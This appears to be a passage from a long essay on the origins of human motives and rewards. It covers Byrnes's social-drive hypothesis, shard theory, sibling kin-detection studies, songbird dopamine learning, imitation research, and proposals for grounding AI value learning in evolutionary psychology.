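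This is Byrnes's sympathy reward. He argues that the same circuit also produces approval reward, with no extra parts. The detectors respond most strongly when someone turns to face us, makes eye contact or calls out to us, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about us. So the forager gets the reward most often when the best climber is looking at him and seems pleased. He comes to want her to be pleased with him in particular. Later he gets a smaller reward just for imagining how he would look to her, which Byrnes identifies with pride.

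Because learning extends the detectors, who receives sympathy will vary. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says the flag reliably responds to family members and not to bacteria. For anything in between, the response depends on the person and the culture. Some people, for example, care about the feelings of flies.

In the same interview, Sutskever suggests a simpler origin for empathy, that we model others with the circuits we use to model ourselves because that is efficient. *Reward Function Design* gives a reason to doubt that shared circuits are enough. Watching someone else eat honey does not feed the watcher, and a good learner will come to distinguish watching from eating. Byrnes's circuit avoids this problem because its predictor learns only from the forager's own feelings, so seeing other people's feelings does not train the empathic response away.

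### How to test the hypothesis

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but less confident about the role of attention. He calls the social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he does not know which cells would represent friend and enemy. He cites animal experiments in which rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly with. He concedes that the rats might simply find happy squeaks rewarding.

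He suggests finding the flag by locating an innate detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its signals go and examining each target. His best guess is that the flag is in the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found their neurons. Those neurons are probably not the flag, because mice that could hear and smell their sisters through the divider had strong evidence that the sisters were there, yet their need for company still grew.

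If researchers found better candidate cells, they could test them by teaching a mouse that a tone means her sister is about to arrive. The cells should start responding to the tone, and silencing them should remove any social reward the tone produces without making a tone that predicts food less attractive. Researchers could also repeat the rat experiments with deafened rats. If these rats still freed their friends, squeaks could not be the explanation.

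The hypothesis predicts that people who barely react to strangers at the edge of vision but react strongly to eye contact should care more about being liked and less about how others feel. Researchers could test this by measuring those reactions through pupil size and skin conductance, then comparing them with how much the same people help when nobody will know. Byrnes uses the reverse pattern to explain why many autistic people seem to have less need for admiration but ordinary compassion. This explanation came after the observation, so it supports the hypothesis less than a successful prediction would.

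### Shard theory

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a rival account called shard theory. It also assumes that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, but it doesn't include special circuits for beliefs about other people. In this theory, the innate rewards are simple, such as sugar, and a person's values form as the brain learns from these rewards.

Turner and Pope use the example of a baby who drinks juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. The baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in front of him, and later to plan how to get some from another room. They call this learned influence on decisions a shard, and it becomes active in situations like those in which it was rewarded. They describe an adult's values as a large collection of shards that compete and bargain.

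On this view, the grounding problem largely disappears because the genome never has to find the concept of admiration. A child who is fed, held and comforted by people who are pleased with him will form a shard that seeks their approval. Turner argues that engineers struggle to find the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network even though they can inspect all of it, and that finding a learned concept in a brain would be much harder for the genome.

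Byrnes's predictors offer one answer to Turner because they learn where the concept is. Byrnes's argument about unseen spiders is also an objection to shard theory. If approval mattered only because it once led to food and hugs, a forager who could feed himself should gradually stop caring about the approval of people who give him nothing, but many adults still care.

Shard theorists have two replies. The first is that approval continues to bring food, safety and touch throughout most people's lives, so it stays associated with those rewards. The second is that a value learned through reward need not be a continuing prediction of reward. Someone who already values his friends' respect will make plans that preserve it, and may avoid experiences that would make him stop caring about it.

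All children could learn to value other people even if only food and touch were innately rewarding, because every infant who survives has been fed and held by somebody. The reliability that impressed Sutskever therefore does not establish that valuing other people is innate.

The mouse experiments so far fit both accounts, since soft touch is the kind of simple reward that shard theory allows. Liu and colleagues also tested mice that had lacked certain touch neurons from early in development. After isolation, these mice sought less contact than ordinary mice, but still more than if they had not been isolated. Shard theory predicts that a mouse that gets no pleasant touch, warmth or food from others will never come to value their company, whereas an innate detector based on smell or sound could still make company rewarding. The experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts, because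 the mice still had other touch neurons and had grown up with the usual warmth and milk.

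## Evolved motives in humans: behavioural and comparative studies

Researchers cannot raise children without touch, or switch off neurons in their brains, to find out which social rewards are innate. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, instead choose a problem that human ancestors must have faced, work out what information would have helped to solve it, and test whether people's feelings depend on that information today. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) expect this work to show that the mind contains many specialised systems, each with its own concepts, rules and triggers. The approach has probably worked best in explaining how people recognise their siblings.

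### Recognising a sibling

In the simulation by Rosseau and colleagues, an agent's concern for another player depended on the fraction of genes they shared, which the researchers supplied. A person has to estimate this fraction. Mistakes would have harmed human ancestors, who could waste help on non-relatives or have children with a close relative, and such children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene.

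*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person. A high index makes us want to help that person and makes the idea of sex with them disgusting.

The index has to be based on cues, because people can't see each other's genes. A child couldn't learn from experience which cues predict relatedness, since she would first have to know who her relatives were. Lieberman and colleagues therefore looked for cues that would have been reliable in ancestral camps. The best is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then almost certainly your sibling. Only the older of two siblings can see this, so the younger has to use a less reliable cue, the number of years they lived together as children.

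This leads to the non-obvious prediction that the more years a younger sibling has lived with an older one, the more he should want to help her and the stronger his sexual aversion to her should be. The number of years should matter much less for an older sibling who saw the newborn with their mother.

More than 600 people, mostly in their late teens or early twenties, answered questionnaires. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked incest between siblings they didn't know among 19 moral wrongs. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with the number of years respondents had lived with their own sibling.

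| Measure | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

A correlation of 0.41 means that years together account for about 17 per cent of the variation in altruism. People with the newborn cue averaged 8.5 on the 16-point altruism scale, and people without it averaged 7.0. Living together took roughly 14 to 18 years to produce the same feelings as the newborn cue. Years together also predicted the answers better than people's beliefs about who their genetic relatives were, even for siblings they believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

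Fondness for the people we grow up with could explain the altruism, but not why living with them for longer also makes sex with them more repellent. A taboo learned from parents could explain the aversion, but it isn't clear why it would depend on years together only when the newborn cue is absent.

The study has weaknesses, though. Lieberman and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had watched their mother with the baby. They counted the cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling was born and was certain that they had the same mother. Older children also often help to look after a baby, which could make them more generous later without any kinship index.

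Stable or traditional families could produce both long co-residence and strict morals. To rule this out, the researchers looked at same-sex siblings. Years lived with a same-sex sibling did not predict opposition to incest (a correlation of −0.01), but this comparison included only 30 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.37 and 0.35.

### Later tests of the sibling cues

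In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) repeated the altruism test with 802 people and 1,356 sibling pairs in California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. In Dominica they interviewed people in a remote village of about 600, where most families grow their own food and mothers commonly breastfeed. Villagers said, for example, how willing they would be to serve a sibling's jail sentence. Again, years of living together mattered more when the newborn cue was absent.

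Lieberman also co-wrote this paper. One of its two Californian samples has the same age range, mean age and standard deviation as the 2007 altruism sample, so it may not be an independent test.

Sznycer and colleagues also tested whether seeing one's father with a newborn works as a kinship cue. This cue would help children distinguish full siblings from half-siblings, but it would mislead some, because an estimated 2 to 9 per cent of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child. The cue had no effect on altruism. The theory gave reasons to expect either result, so this one is not evidence for or against it.

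A Finnish population study, *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, controls better for differences between families. It compares each person's relationships across their siblings, so anything the whole family shares, such as religion or income, cancels out. Both cues still predicted more contact, closeness and help between adult siblings. A working paper with what appears to be the same analysis, *Relationship quality among younger and middle-aged siblings*, adds that years together mattered only when the newborn cue was absent.

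The evidence on sexual aversion is less consistent. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found support for the newborn cue but also for a sensitive period in early childhood, which Lieberman and colleagues had argued against. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports almost the reverse of the 2007 pattern. Women's reactions to incest depended on time living with a sister, but did not depend in the same way on time living with a brother, although the data were limited. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* did not support a related claim that women avoid male relatives on their fertile days. In a large population sample, *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people object more to incest the closer the relatives are,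 but could not determine whether cultural norms explain this.

The evidence for altruism is therefore fairly good, and the evidence for aversion is suggestive. If the theory is right, the motive depends on cues and can attach to the wrong person, which a general statement such as "people care about their relatives" leaves out. For example, unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, as the theory predicts, although critics have questioned the marriage records.

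### Two lists of human motives

Kin detection is one motive system, and anyone who wanted to infer the innate drives would need all of them. Psychologists have compiled lists.

In 2010, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues revised Maslow's pyramid of needs. For each motive, they asked what evolutionary function it serves, when in life it develops and what triggers it. Their pyramid has seven levels, from the bottom up: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They removed self-actualisation, which Maslow had put at the top, because they thought that artistic or intellectual achievement largely serves status and mating.

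Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis (2013) asked which tasks in the way of life of human ancestors required flexible, goal-directed behaviour. They arrived at fifteen motives: hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, lust, attraction, love, nurture, hoarding, creating, affiliation, status, justice, curiosity and play.

The lists all include eating, safety, company, status, sex and children. They differ mainly on whether curiosity, play and justice are separate motives or means to other motives. The difference matters because a designer who based a reward function on Kenrick's list might leave out the preference for novelty that Singh and colleagues' forgetful bird needed.

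Neither method settles the disagreement. Evolutionary reasoning can show that curiosity would have been useful, but this is true whether curiosity was innate or children learned that exploring is useful. Both lists are also less detailed than the sibling research. They name motives without giving cues or relative strengths, and neither lists siblings separately.

### Whether status is an innate goal

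Status is on both lists, but researchers disagree about whether the desire for it is innate. In a 2015 review, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They argued that low status harms well-being and health, that people pursue status in many cultures, and that they want it even when it brings no other benefit.

The opposing view is that status is a learned reward, much as approval is in shard theory. In nearly every society, high-status people get more help, food and attractive partners, so children almost everywhere can learn that status brings these benefits. As adults, they may still want status even when it brings none of them.

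The sibling research shows what a stronger case for an innate status motive would need. Lieberman and colleagues could name two cues that the genome might plausibly specify, and could argue that no child could learn them by trial and error. Both steps are harder for status. A hunter, a monk and a chess player gain status in completely different ways, so it is hard to name cues that the genome could specify, which is one form of the grounding problem. A child can also observe what follows when other people admire her, so she might learn to seek status from experience.

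An innate drive could still rely on simpler signals that accompany status everywhere, such as who looks at whom, who gives way and who others stop to listen to. Researchers could test whether infants find these signals rewarding before they have had much chance to learn what status brings. If they do, the innate reward may be for attention or deference, and what we call "status" would be something adults build from it.

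### Brain size and social competition

One popular account of human evolution makes status and rivalry central. According to the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s, primates evolved large brains to keep track of friends, rivals and alliances. Its main evidence was that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups.

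In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, fruit-eaters had brains about 25 per cent larger than those of leaf-eaters. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and often harder to open, so eating it may have required a larger brain, but it also supplies more energy, which may have made a larger brain possible. Two years later, Wartel and colleagues showed that such results depend heavily on which brain measurements and predictors researchers use.

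Comparisons between living species cannot show directly what caused brains to become larger in the human lineage. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model in which individuals divide their energy between growing a brain, growing the rest of the body and reproducing. A bigger brain uses more energy but helps an individual obtain energy by overcoming challenges. They varied the mix of challenges to see which produced brains and bodies of human size. The best fit was 60 per cent ecological challenges (such as finding food alone), 30 per cent cooperative challenges (such as finding food with others) and 10 per cent competition between groups, with almost no contribution from competition between individuals.

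These percentages describe the challenges in a model that fits adult brain and body sizes, so they are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how brains turn energy into skill. We also can't infer motives from brain size, because a large brain could help its owner find fruit, share it or steal it.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy proposes that human infants who were good at engaging adults other than their mothers were more likely to survive, because mothers had children at short intervals and needed help to raise them. On this account, some of the human appetite for attention and shared feeling evolved in babies who needed care, before they were old enough to compete for rank.

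### The matching problem

In 2020, the philosopher Subrena Smith made an objection that would apply to every explanation in this section. She argued that researchers who explain a present-day motive by ancestral selection must show that our ancestors had a mechanism that produced it, that people today have the same kind of mechanism, and that today's mechanism descends from the ancestral one and still does what selection favoured it for. She called this the matching problem and concluded that evolutionary psychologists have no way to solve it.

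The sibling questionnaires are evidence about people today. They do not show how people thought 100,000 years ago, and fossils cannot show this either. A general ability to learn might also build a similar mechanism in each child who grows up in a family. Behaviour today would then match ancestral behaviour even though no specialised mechanism had been inherited.

Defenders reply that Smith asks for more evidence than biologists usually have. Biologists have no fossils of ancestral immune responses, but they are confident that immune systems evolved to fight infection, because immune systems are so well suited to it. This is a fair reply to a demand for direct proof, but biologists can examine immune cells, whereas psychologists infer the kinship index from behaviour, and many different psychological mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

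Comparison with other animals helps more. Sznycer and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers moved newborn ground squirrels between litters. Squirrels raised together were later equally unaggressive towards each other, whether or not they were related. Other primates also seem to use familiarity as a cue to kinship. If many related species share a mechanism, their common ancestor probably had it too, which partly provides the match that Smith demands. The argument works for hunger, touch and perhaps kin detection, but not for motives with no clear counterpart in other species, such as pride in a poem.

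The objection also matters less to researchers who only want to know what people find rewarding now, because they can keep the finding about siblings without the claim about its history. Deducing motives from ancestral conditions requires that claim.

### Proposals for AI alignment

Several writers have proposed using this research to tell an AI system what people value, and Sotala (2016) makes the most detailed proposal in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He objects to treating people's choices as their values. In one experiment, children could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five anyway. A system that learned only from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

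Sotala defines human values as concepts that have become associated with reward and that people now value for their own sake. People experience the association as a feeling that the concept itself is good or bad. His account of incest fits the sibling research. If growing up together makes the idea of sex with a sibling repellent, people will condemn incest immediately and look for reasons afterwards. Participants in a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt did this even when the story they were judging ruled out pregnancy.

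An AI system would first learn what a person finds rewarding, including food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living with it, and so how they would come to value it.

Taken alone, that last step would justify the drug that keeps our forager blissful while his neighbours raise his children. Sotala would guard against this by judging the system's actions by the person's present values, so the system could not rewrite someone's brain if they would object now. He also considers letting the system nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values allow it. He accepts that the order in which people consider dilemmas may affect their conclusions, so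 a system that chose the order could partly determine their values.

The proposal gives a good reason to study feelings and concepts as well as choices, but it isn't yet a method. Sotala says it is not specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. It also assumes that evolution favours reward functions close to the optimal one, although simulated populations in identical conditions have evolved opposite rewards.

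Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, in "Mammalian Value Systems", divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, they use the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's work, which identified emotional systems such as fear, care, play and distress at separation. A system that assumed these motives from the start would have fewer possible reward functions to consider when it interpreted behaviour. It could guess that a crying child wants her mother, but the assumption would give it little help in judging whether her parents should accept a job abroad, because that depends mostly on human cognition and culture.

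Evolution might also suggest the form of a reward function, but not its content. Animals have many specific motives that stand in for fitness, and something must weigh these against each other, because an animal that is both hungry and afraid still has to do one thing or the other. Having many motives therefore does not by itself show that engineers should avoid a single master objective, as some conclude. Evolution's long record of failures is also only weak evidence that alignment is difficult, because evolution works by trial and error even on easy problems.

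The most ambitious proposal is *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that defines human values as people's evolved adaptations for preferring some outcomes to others. This definition is meant to replace Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. AI systems that are already nearly aligned would do most of the research needed to fill in the definition. The essay concedes that much of current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested stories.

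A commenter on the essay objected that human values include ambition and dominance, and that concern for all of humanity is a late development that evolution would not lead us to expect. The essayist replied that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share. This restriction makes the definition safer but much less informative, because it rules out killing everyone but does not specify how to trade individual freedom against social cohesion.

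The definition also has a problem where evolved tastes no longer suit people's lives, as with sugar. For these cases the essay uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is the idea the definition was meant to replace. A complete account of the adaptations would still leave out what culture adds. It might explain why a forager dislikes unfairness, but not why he came to think selling honey to tourists is unfair.

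## How social learning changes what people find rewarding

Suppose the forager's son refuses to sell honey to tourists because his uncles condemn the trade. Their disapproval could have changed him in three ways. He may believe that anyone who sells honey loses the camp's help, in which case he wants the same things as before but has changed his mind about how to get them. He may have heard so many scoldings that the idea of a sale feels bad before he thinks about consequences, in which case his value function has changed. Or selling may have become unpleasant in itself, in which case his reward function now contains a penalty that his genes did not specify.

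We could tell these apart by removing the disapproval and watching what he does.

| What the uncles changed | When he learns that they no longer mind | After many sales that nobody condemns |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | He sells | He sells |
| A learned value | He still hesitates | The hesitation fades |
| The reward | He still hesitates | He still dislikes selling |

Rigoli (2025) argues in *On the origin of the reward function* that learning can create new rewards, citing an animal version of the first test. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal, so a desire for the sugar water does not explain why they pressed it.

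Rigoli concludes that the signal had become an end in itself, but the experiment rules out only the first row of the table. A rat that gave the signal a value of 10 before the sickness will keep valuing it until experience corrects the estimate. If the value halves each time the signal appears and nothing good follows, it falls to about 0.3 after five appearances. A signal with a reward of its own would never lose its appeal this way, but psychologists usually find that signals like this one do. Rigoli uses "reward function" to mean the numbers that a planning animal attaches to outcomes, a definition that covers both of the lower rows.

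Values can still become quite independent of the rewards that created them. Rescorla taught animals that a visual signal predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the signal. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the signal but kept responding to the tone. Much of what people learn from one another, such as the worth of a title or a medal, is many more steps removed from food.

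### How a finch learns what to sing

Songbirds provide the clearest evidence that social learning can change the reward itself. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, by about 35 days of age. He then practises it tens of thousands of times, without being given food for singing it well, until his song becomes stable at around 90 days.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues made adult finches hear apparent mistakes in their own singing. In a little under half of the renditions, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one syllable. The researchers recorded 125 midbrain neurons in 26 birds, and 17 of the neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 per cent when the syllable was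 undistorted. Most of the neurons whose connections they could trace to Area X, a region needed for song learning, responded this way.

The rise was larger for a syllable the researchers distorted half the time than for one they distorted a fifth of the time, as we would expect of a prediction error. But when the birds silently listened to recordings of the same sounds, the neurons' activity did not differ between clean and distorted syllables. The sounds are therefore good or bad only when the bird is trying to sing something in particular.

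Suppose one finch has memorised a note at 600 hertz and another has memorised it at 700, and both have recently been missing by 50 hertz. If each now sings at 640, the first is 40 hertz away and his dopamine should rise, while the second is 60 away and his should fall. Even if the birds were genetically identical, the first would learn to repeat that sound and the second would learn to avoid it.

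In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in six juveniles as they practised without artificial distortion. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the bird's adult version, relative to his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine in Area X rose after the better attempts for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after the worse ones for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

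However, if dopamine guides how the song develops, the adult song will match whatever dopamine reinforced, so that match doesn't show that the tutor's song set the target. Two other findings offer some evidence that it did. Kasdin and colleagues saw higher dopamine when a juvenile included a sound from the tutor's syllable that he was just starting to adopt. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, found neurons outside the dopamine system whose firing varied with how similar a juvenile's syllables were to his tutor's.

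Experiments that manipulate dopamine also provide some causal evidence. Earlier researchers made adult finches raise the pitch of a syllable by stimulating the dopamine connections to Area X whenever the birds sang it at a high pitch. In a 2026 preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts report that suppressing dopamine signalling at the start of each song sequence made adult song gradually deteriorate. Nobody has yet manipulated dopamine at single syllables in juveniles, which Kasdin and colleagues consider necessary to prove that dopamine drives the original learning.

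Researchers have also implanted part of the standard directly. *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* (Zhao and Roberts, 2020) describes using light to activate a pathway from a hearing area to a song area in young finches that had no tutor. Birds that received long pulses grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and those that received short pulses sang abnormally short ones. In UT Southwestern's *Implanted memories teach birds a song* (2019), Roberts stresses that the light controlled only duration. When the researchers cut the pathway after a bird had formed his memory, he could still produce the song, so the brain must store the memory somewhere else.

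Researchers don't know how the brain compares a performance with its memory of the tutor's song. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, identified a hearing-related area that connects to the dopamine midbrain, and found that damage to it impairs song learning. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that such circuits learn to cancel the tutor's song. After enough exposure, a perfect copy would produce almost no activity, while a mistake would produce activity that can serve as an error signal. In their simulation of the circuit, this signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learner to copy a real song.

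A young finch is selective about which sounds it adopts as its standard. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, a review, describes an experiment in which a live tutor's song released dopamine in a juvenile's song area but a recording did not, even a recording of his recent tutor. When researchers stimulated the juvenile's brain during playback, he learned from the recording. The difference between live and recorded tutoring can be smaller. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, juveniles taught by playback reached a similarity score of 48, compared with 65 for juveniles with continuous access to a tutor.

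We can describe this as one fixed reward function, "match the song in memory", whose inputs include the memory, or we can say that each bird acquires its own reward function from its tutor. The two descriptions lead to the same predictions. In both, the genome supplies the rule that the bird should match a song, and the bird learns which song from its tutor.

### Does imitation change what people want?

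Nobody has traced a circuit like this in people, so the human evidence is mostly behavioural. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing how they had earned them. Afterwards, discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children had adopted their peers' goal. But the children might instead have concluded that the discs must be good for something. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show the children that the discs can't be exchanged for anything and see whether they still work for them.

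In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) compared mathematical models of imitation. Adults chose repeatedly between symbols that paid out with different probabilities, and on some trials they saw another player's choice but not its result. Suppose a participant values the left symbol at 4 and the right at 5, and the other player chooses left. Under the first hypothesis, the participant becomes more likely to choose left next time, but his values stay at 4 and 5. Under the second, he works out what the other player seems to value and uses that as a separate guide. Under the third, he treats the other player's choice as a reward to himself, so the value of left might rise to 6 and stay there until his own results correct it.

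The third model fitted best in two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, and again in a third with 302. Imitation therefore seems to have a lasting effect on learned values. This result belongs in the middle row of the table, although the word "pseudo-reward" in the paper's title can suggest that matching someone had itself become rewarding. All the participants were trying to win points, and another player's choice is evidence about which symbol earns them. Participants also imitated skilled players and largely ignored unskilled ones, as people would if they were using the choices as information. To show that matching had become rewarding, the researchers would need to find that participants give up points to match a player who they know has no useful information.

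Children sometimes do something close to this. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, using some steps that achieved nothing. When the box was transparent, so that the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children still copied them. Psychologists call the children's behavior over-imitation.

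One explanation is that children think the unnecessary steps are needed. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) trained children to point out an adult's unnecessary actions and told them to leave such actions out, but the children still copied them. Lyons and colleagues concluded that watching an adult act deliberately distorts a child's understanding of how the object works. Ben Kenward (2012) favours another explanation, that children learn the useless step as a rule about how the task ought to be done. In his study, preschoolers protested when a puppet skipped the step. Such a rule is a better candidate for a new reward than a mistaken belief about how an object works. However, children might follow the rule only because they expect it to please adults. Testing that would require children who know the step is useless and think nobody will ever find out whether they did it.

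### Whose example counts, and whose approval

If other people fill in part of the human reward function, it matters which people. Maciej Chudek, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds a video in which bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The children's odds of later copying the watched adult were more than twice their odds of copying the ignored one. In a second experiment, an adult who had drawn attention while handling objects influenced how children used objects but not which foods they preferred, while an adult who had drawn attention while choosing food influenced only their food preferences.

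Approval for one action also shapes later behaviour. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 users of several platforms. They modelled each user as learning the average rate at which posts bring likes and weighing it against the effort of posting. Someone who usually gets 20 likes loses more by waiting a day than someone who gets two, so the model predicts that people will post sooner when likes have been plentiful, and the data fitted this prediction. Because popular users may differ in other ways, the researchers also ran an online experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received for posting pictures. People posted faster when they received more likes.

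Likes therefore work as rewards in the broad sense that they change behaviour. People must learn to link a heart-shaped icon with approval, but the study doesn't show whether likes matter only as signs of approval. If they do, people should lose interest in them once they learn that the likes come from a program.

### Henrich, Heyes and Byrnes

Researchers disagree about which parts of this process are innate. Henrich, an anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that natural selection gave people specific biases for learning from others, such as a tendency to copy those who are successful, prestigious or in the majority. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide that some Amazonian peoples prepare in many steps over several days. A cook who skipped some of the steps would still get rid of the bitter taste but could poison her family over the years.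 Where nobody can see why a step matters, children who copy everything will do better than those who copy only what they understand.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that much of people's ability to learn from others is itself learned. On her account, babies connect the sight of an action with the feeling of performing it because adults imitate them and they see their own hands. Children then learn which people are worth copying. She accepts that human genes make a difference, but mainly by making children more sociable, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning in general.

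The prestige experiment doesn't show whether Henrich or Heyes is right, because three-year-olds have had years to learn that people whom others watch are worth watching. Studies of infants are more informative. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any of 11 gestures. This favours Heyes, although defenders of newborn imitation dispute the study's methods. Differences between cultures also give her some support. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found that children of the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin, rarely copied useless steps. Henrich could reply that a bias may develop late, or only where children need it.

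Steven Byrnes instead places the innate part in the approval reward that his proposed social circuit would generate. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two routes by which such a reward could lead someone to take pride in, say, being a wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, his friends admire connoisseurs, so talking about wine brings him their approval, real or imagined. On the "desire-first" route, he already loves wine. When he meets someone who talks about it with passion, his excitement turns into admiration for that person. He then wants to be someone such a person would admire.

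Byrnes is unsure about the details of the desire-first route, and suspects it may also involve "cross-talk" between a person's own liking and their thoughts about other people's feelings. He regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum, but they suggest different predictions. If the man admired his friends before he liked wine, his pride should weaken when he is among people who find connoisseurs ridiculous. If he liked wine first, he is more likely to look for new friends. A study that followed teenagers for several years could record whether they liked an activity before or after they admired someone who did it.

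Imagined approval also complicates the test with the forager's son. *Reward Function Design* suggests that people may imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day. If the son pictures his grandfather's disgust every time he sells honey, each sale brings a new penalty, even if the grandfather is dead and nobody else objects. His dislike would then persist, as in the bottom row of the table, without any new reward for or against selling. To detect this, we would need to know what he is imagining.

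### What evolution leaves open

A biologist who knew everything about the evolution of zebra finches could predict that a young male will try to match a tutor's song, but not which song that will be. If social learning also fills in parts of the human reward function, we can at best infer from ancestral conditions which parts it fills in and what kinds of thing can fill them. Reward would also be harder to infer from behaviour, which is already compatible with many reward functions, because each adult's behaviour would reflect a different mixture of innate and cultural rewards.

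Rigoli and Lennon try to separate innate rewards from acquired ones by assuming that innate rewards are the same everywhere and acquired rewards differ between cultures. They give the example of medieval French serfs, for whom punishment by the local lord could have made obedience valuable in itself. The assumption is useful but too simple. Rigoli accepts that innate rewards differ in strength from person to person, and cultures can share an acquired reward because children everywhere learn the same lesson, as may be true of status.

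The taste for chilli is a good test case because we know more about it than about most other likings. Chilli's active ingredient, capsaicin, triggers the receptor that detects painful heat, so people are innately averse to it. Yet hundreds of millions of people enjoy eating chilli every day.

Chillies grew only in the Americas until Europeans carried them elsewhere after 1492. People in Thailand and India have had about 20 generations to get used to them, far too few for natural selection to have produced a new taste from scratch. Differences between cuisines must therefore be mostly cultural.

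Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980) studied a Mexican village where nearly everyone ate chilli. Small children disliked it, but most came to like it between the ages of about five and eight, as they ate with older people who enjoyed it and did not force it on them. Mere exposure is probably not enough to cause this change, because the village's dogs and pigs ate chilli in scraps every day but chose plain food when they could.

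Twin studies seem to suggest the opposite. Outi Törnwall and colleagues (2012) asked young adult Finnish twins how pleasant they found spicy food and the burning sensation, and estimated that genes accounted for 18 to 58 per cent of the variation in answers, depending on the question. Such estimates come from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. In the simplest version, if identical twins' answers correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the genetic share is twice the difference, or 40 per cent.

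This is a share of the differences among Finns, so it can't be used to work out how much of any one person's liking is innate. In a village where everyone grows up eating chilli, culture might explain almost none of the differences between neighbours, even though nobody there would like chilli without it. Conversely, if all newborns disliked the burn equally, a twin study would put the genetic share of that dislike at zero, because there would be no differences to explain. The genes behind the differences among Finns may affect how much the burn hurts, or how much someone enjoys a thrill, and so how easily they acquire the taste.

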